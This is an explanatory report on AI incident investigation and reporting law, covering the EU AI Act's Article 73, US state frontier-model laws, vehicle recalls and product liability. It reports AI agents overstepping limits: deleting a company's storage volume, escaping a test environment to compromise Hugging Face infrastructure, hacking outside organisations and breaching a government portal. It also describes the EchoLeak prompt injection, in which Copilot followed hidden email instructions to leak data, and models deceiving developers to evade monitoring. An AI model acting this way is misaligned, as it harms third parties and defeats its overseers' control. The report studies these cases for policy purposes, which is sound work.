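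The groups are meant to work together, since system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors. The overly powerful access token in the PocketOS deletion was a contextual factor, and a list of the token's permissions would confirm it. The agent may also have misunderstood what the storage volume contained, or understood and deleted it anyway. Its reasoning from before the deletion could help investigators tell which happened, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

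Investigators outside the company often lack such records. In 2025, researchers discovered EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem, but its public notices did not explain how the attack succeeded. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the fix addresses the cause or only that particular attack.

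Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the system, the tools involved and logs with private details removed. Developers should keep complete logs, a history of changes and the state of each tool before, during and after the event, and give them to investigators on request. Settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, can help recreate what happened.

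Complete logs may contain people's medical questions or passwords, so keeping them forever would create a new hazard. When the framework appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Ezell and colleagues favour a similar limited default, which developers would extend after an incident or for risky uses such as financial decisions. Thirty days may be too short for harms that surface slowly. A claimant might not learn that an agent mishandled her form until her appeal reaches a tribunal six months later.

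The framework is still a proposal. Its worked example, EchoLeak, relies on public information, so it is better at showing what information is missing than at showing that investigators with full records would reach the right answer.

### What organisations say they did

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses on a much larger scale. They used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the reported responses to the incident from each article and found none in 2,803 of them. The model then classified 6,893 of the remaining entries, assigning up to five kinds of response to each.

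Popchanovska and colleagues started from a list of risk controls that MIT researchers had compiled from 13 existing frameworks. Those frameworks mostly describe what organisations ought to do, so the list did not cover some of what happens in practice. They added four broad categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial. They also added narrower categories for investigating an incident and for training or supporting people.

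| Added response | Share of entries in each of the three collections |
|---|---|
| Incident investigation | 30–43% |
| Legal and regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Restriction or withdrawal | 20–25% |
| Financial and market measures | 13–16% |
| Avoidance or denial | 3–4% |

To test the labels, two people classified 300 entries independently. For each pair of label sets *A* and *B*, the researchers measured

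overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*|/|*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. Across all 300 entries the two people's overlap was 0.66, while the model's overlap with each of them was 0.76 and 0.81. The model was thus about as consistent as a person, but this does not show that its labels were right. Both the people and the model worked from the names of the categories without their definitions. In one entry, an executive's reply to a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you", counted as denial.

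Denial is probably more common than the figures suggest, because a company that stays silent seldom makes the news. It can also prolong harm, since regulators and customers may not press for a correction if they believe nothing went wrong. But a company can deny a failure and still make corrections. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority, while maintaining that it complied with the law. Air Canada promised to update its chatbot but refused to refund Moffatt, so the update might have protected later passengers but would not have recovered the money Moffatt had lost.

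Popchanovska and colleagues stress that their study does not measure whether any response worked. It records what journalists reported, including promises that companies may not have kept. After many of its AI-written articles turned out to contain errors, the technology news site CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write them, but the following month it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. Journalists are also more likely to cover lawsuits and fines than repairs that nobody outside a company sees. The high share of legal action in the study is therefore not evidence that legal action is the best way to prevent another incident.

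A developer can measure the effect of its own remedy more directly. If the benefits office checks *n* similar, independent claims after a repair and finds no recurrence, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 100 claims that limit is 3 per cent, so the check could easily miss a fault as rare as Anthropic's original routing error. The office would need about 1,000 correct results to lower the limit to 0.3 per cent. It should also choose claims like those that went wrong, because checking a thousand claims from people paid weekly would not test for a fault that affects only people paid monthly.

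## What regulators require after an incident

After the faulty wage update, the benefits office may have to report what happened to a regulator, as well as to the people whose payments it held. A law can require a report when a system malfunctions, when somebody suffers harm, or when an event shows that the risk of harm has risen. Most AI laws combine these triggers, and the combination determines whether regulators hear about a failure that hurt nobody, or about harm from a system that worked as specified.

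### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. Article 73 requires the provider of such a system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

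- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An event meets the definition only if it leads to harm, whether or not the system malfunctioned. If an officer clears the 300 wrongly flagged claims before any payment is due, the error has caused no harm and the provider does not have to report it.

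The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, proposed that a malfunction occurs when a function does not perform as intended, or when a system falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Under this interpretation, failing to meet a user's reasonable expectations is not in itself a malfunction.

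The draft lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. These categories are broad, so the requirement of serious harm is the main limit on which events qualify.

The Commission decides whether an event caused a harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the event. An indirect cause is enough, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

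The threshold for serious harm depends on what is harmed. Harm to health can qualify if it leads to a stay in hospital. Property damage must leave the property unfit for its purpose and should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible, as when an organisation loses patient data that nobody can reliably restore. If an agent deleted a power company's records and the hosting company recovered them all, as Railway apparently did for PocketOS, the deletion would probably not meet this threshold.

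### Harm from a system that works

The draft is less consistent about systems that harm people while working as specified. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. Taken literally, that description would exclude the health-care algorithm that predicted costs accurately but passed over sick Black patients.

The Commission's examples of reportable incidents include systems that could be working exactly as designed, so an investigator who compared them with their specifications might find no deviation. One system selects which areas lose electricity during a shortage and relies on a stand-in for household income, so poor areas lose power more often. Another ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that correlates with a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up.

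The examples seem the better guide. The Act lists "incident" as an alternative to "malfunctioning", so the word would add little if it also required a departure from the plan. The Commission also wants to align its rules with the OECD's framework, under which using a working system can cause an incident.

Even on the broader reading, many harms would go unreported. Debt, for example, is not on the Act's list. If slow reviews put claimants into debt, the provider would have to report it only if the debt led to a listed harm, such as serious harm to a claimant's health, or if the delays infringed fundamental rights.

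The Commission interprets the Act as requiring reports only of serious infringements of rights, although the Act does not say they must be serious. Under the draft, providers would report only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Providers might therefore not have to report one family's eviction, but they probably would have to report thousands of wrongly withheld payments to one ethnic group.

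### General-purpose models and deadlines

The AI Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Article 55 requires their providers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The definition in Article 3(49) covers AI systems, not models, so the Commission has had to explain how it applies to models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that its guidance is not binding. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises them, and the table compares them with the deadlines in Article 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

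| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms the shared interests of people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
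| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, and under Article 73 the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. Companies that follow the code also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

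The provider of a high-risk system must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and modified logs as possible alterations. A provider that wants to return quickly to an older version would be wise to send a short notice first.

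Deployers also have duties. If the benefits office bought its system from a provider and discovered a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. Once the national authority receives the provider's report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches does not depend on injury or lasting damage, so it is closer than Article 73 to a risk-based trigger. But TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no clear deadline applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended and no concrete harm follows. OpenAI reported the wiki incident even though nobody had shown measurable harm. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.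 The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company. The law is not clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported, so the missing report does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the rules.

### Has Article 73 taken effect?

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in recruitment or public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products.

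The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept its original start date of 2 August 2026 and formally already applies.

Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Chapter III, Section 1). A provider could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. A regulator might reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted it to wait. The provider's argument seems stronger, because a duty cannot easily bind providers of high-risk systems before the rules defining those systems apply.

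Older systems may have even longer to comply. The European Parliament and Council kept a rule that exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their designs later change significantly. If public authorities use such systems, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A benefits system that entered service in 2026 and kept the same design might stay outside the high-risk rules for almost four years.

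The guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until November. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reported in summer 2026 that the final version was still unpublished. It seems not to have appeared since, so the draft's interpretations could still change.

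Some systems, such as those in cars and aircraft, will remain largely outside Article 73 even after the postponed rules begin, because they have their own safety laws. Under the AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law already covers injuries. If a sepsis alarm that counted as a medical device missed one patient, medical-device law would determine whether its maker had to report the case. Article 73 could also apply if the alarm systematically missed patients from one ethnic group.

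### State laws in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta, so the main rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. All three apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. It can take four forms:

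- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

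Only the rule on deception can apply when no harm has occurred. It is narrow, because the developer has to find both deception and an increased risk of catastrophe.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary.

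A malfunction alone does not trigger any of these duties. Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 gave many users worse answers but would not have triggered them. The benefits office's wrong flags would not have either, even if a frontier model had produced them and families had lost their homes. Lawmakers wrote the definition of an incident to cover catastrophes, so reports filed under it are a poor source of information about everyday harm.

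### Does the law cover harm before release?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, but legal experts disagree about whether it had to.

Arnold and Llerena write in the legal publication Lawfare that it is unclear whether the state definition covers the incident. The incident does not fit the definition's three categories that require serious harm. It may fit the category for deception if the models tried to mislead OpenAI, but they may simply have used every available means to complete their task. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations arguably does not apply. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher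 risk of catastrophe, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was physically hurt.

Arnold and Llerena object to the rule's structure as well as its narrowness. A developer may need a full investigation to know whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has risen. A law that makes reporting depend on those findings will miss incidents that the reports were meant to help investigate.

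European law raises a similar question about severity. Fischer and Presta write that the EU AI Act's definition arguably would not cover the incident, because it caused no death, injury, infringement of rights or other serious harm the Act lists. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

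The Act also may not apply at all before a company releases a model. MLex (2026) describes an exemption for research, testing and development of systems and models that are not yet on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test.

A developer could argue that it was running a laboratory test. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody planned to do that here. A regulator could reply that laboratory tests are exempt because they normally affect nobody outside, and that this reason no longer applied once the models reached another company's computers. The developer's reading is closer to the Act's wording, although the regulator's reply fits the purpose of the law.

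It is also unclear whether Article 55 applies. According to TNW, its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. Arnold and Llerena identify the other model involved as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the duties might apply through it.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may still cover unreleased models that companies keep in-house. The Act's preamble offers some support for this, since it excuses purely internal use of a model only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. But a preamble can only help interpret the law's articles, not override them.

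Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU is also investigating Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations too. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the Commission's latest questions to both companies. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

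The Commission's questions do not mean that it has found a breach, or that a court would agree the Act applies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU considers its existing powers sufficient, while legal experts doubt how far they extend. The gap could matter more over time because developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions. If the exemption covers any accident during a test, regulators may receive the least information about the models they are most concerned about.

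### Vehicle recalls

Recall law avoids many of these arguments because the test is whether a product is safe enough to stay in use. In the United States, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety, even if nobody has been hurt. The defect can be in the design, so regulators do not have to determine whether any individual copy of the software malfunctioned.

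Waymo's recall over its cars passing stopped school buses is an example. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video showed a driverless Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, later reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

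In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles over illegal passes of stopped buses, although no injuries had been reported. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed in November. Waymo had the same duty to fix the problem whether the software had departed from its specification, which would be a technical failure, or the specification had dealt inadequately with stopped buses, which would be a functional insufficiency.

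Under a rule that required serious harm, all 19 illegal passes in Austin would have counted as near misses. Austin's school district reported more illegal passes after the recall's software update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. A recall does not prove that the remedy works, so a regulator that closed a case once every car had the new software could miss later violations.

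The AI Office has a similar power over AI systems within its remit. The 2026 regulation refers to decisions to restrict a system, withdraw it or recall it from the market. For a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers, withdrawal could resemble OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, except that a regulator would order it.

### The new Product Liability Directive

A recall protects future users but does not compensate people already harmed. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for some of them, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

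Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. The injured person need not show that the manufacturer was careless or that the product departed from its specification. The overheating Olympus cameras would be defective under this test.

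A malfunction can make a claim much easier to prove. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, the court must presume a defect, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Someone harmed by a model that behaved as designed may have to rely on this second presumption.

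The manufacturer generally has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A provider could try to use this defence for strange model behaviour that no known test would have revealed. It would be harder to use for invented facts or flattery, which researchers have documented for years.

The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a European passenger in Jake Moffatt's position could not use it to recover the price of a ticket, and neither could families whose only loss was debt from delayed benefits. Nor does it cover discrimination by itself.

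People with such losses must rely on other laws, which may require them to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use a system. Recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for a liability law that would also settle who pays for harm during testing.

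### Should companies have to report near misses?

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of Article 73's aims. A duty that begins only with serious harm serves that aim poorly. Suppose a fault in the benefits system produces *f* = 10 wrong flags a month, and a share *h* = 1/200 of wrong flags leads to serious harm. The average wait for the first serious harm is

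1/(*f* × *h*) = 1/(10 × 1/200) = 20 months.

If the provider also had to report near misses, the regulator would probably have about ten reports after the first month. It could ask for a repair before anyone lost a home.

Arnold and Llerena add that governments would learn little new from reports of mass casualties. They would base the duty to report on what is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of a risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields or a failed safeguard. Voluntary disclosure is not a reliable substitute, because it draws more scrutiny to companies that are open than to those that stay silent, and it can be slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. The company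 later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Some European laws already require reports before serious harm occurs. Operators of essential services must report cybersecurity incidents that could cause severe disruption, and critical organisations must report events that could significantly disrupt their services. A first notice is usually due within 24 hours. Extending this principle to AI would therefore not be a radical change.

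The main objection to requiring near-miss reports is their volume. If 1,000 providers each reported ten near misses a month and an official spent 15 minutes on each, reading them would take 2,500 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 17 people. Officials could miss serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. The Commission's broad examples, such as any misclassification, would make this worse if serious harm were no longer required for a report.

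DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that an operator using AI in an energy grid or health system may have to notify several authorities about the same event under overlapping AI, cybersecurity and infrastructure laws. It also reports broad industry criticism of vague terms in the AI Act. A company that is unsure whether it must report an event may report everything to be safe, or use the ambiguity to justify reporting nothing.

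A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company can avoid reporting by doing a superficial one. Urgent reports may also distract engineers who are still trying to stop the damage.

Shorter, less frequent reports would solve much of this problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events, with urgent notice only for the most severe, and would let companies combine and anonymise some cases. In the example above, officials would need about 250 hours to read one monthly summary from each provider, instead of 2,500. Summaries lose detail, so the regulator would also need the power to request the records behind a worrying number.

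Confidentiality is harder to settle. A report may contain trade secrets, personal data or details of a weakness that attackers could use before anyone repairs it. But if one agency keeps the report to itself, other companies with the same weakness cannot learn from it. Arnold and Llerena favour clear confidentiality rules, with reports shared among the authorities that can act on them and published where it is safe. They criticise state laws that limit what agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI.

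When an AI system causes harm without malfunctioning, the provider may need to file a somewhat different kind of report, because there may be no single event to describe. The provider may also be unable to tell which patients the system harmed, as in the Swedish screening trial. It could instead report the rate of missed cancers, which a regulator could compare with the rate under ordinary screening.

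European medical-device law already requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. A similar rule for the benefits system could require a report whenever the average payment delay, or the share of flagged claimants who miss their rent, rose clearly above an agreed level. The office could calculate the delays from its own payment records, but it would have to ask claimants about missed rent.
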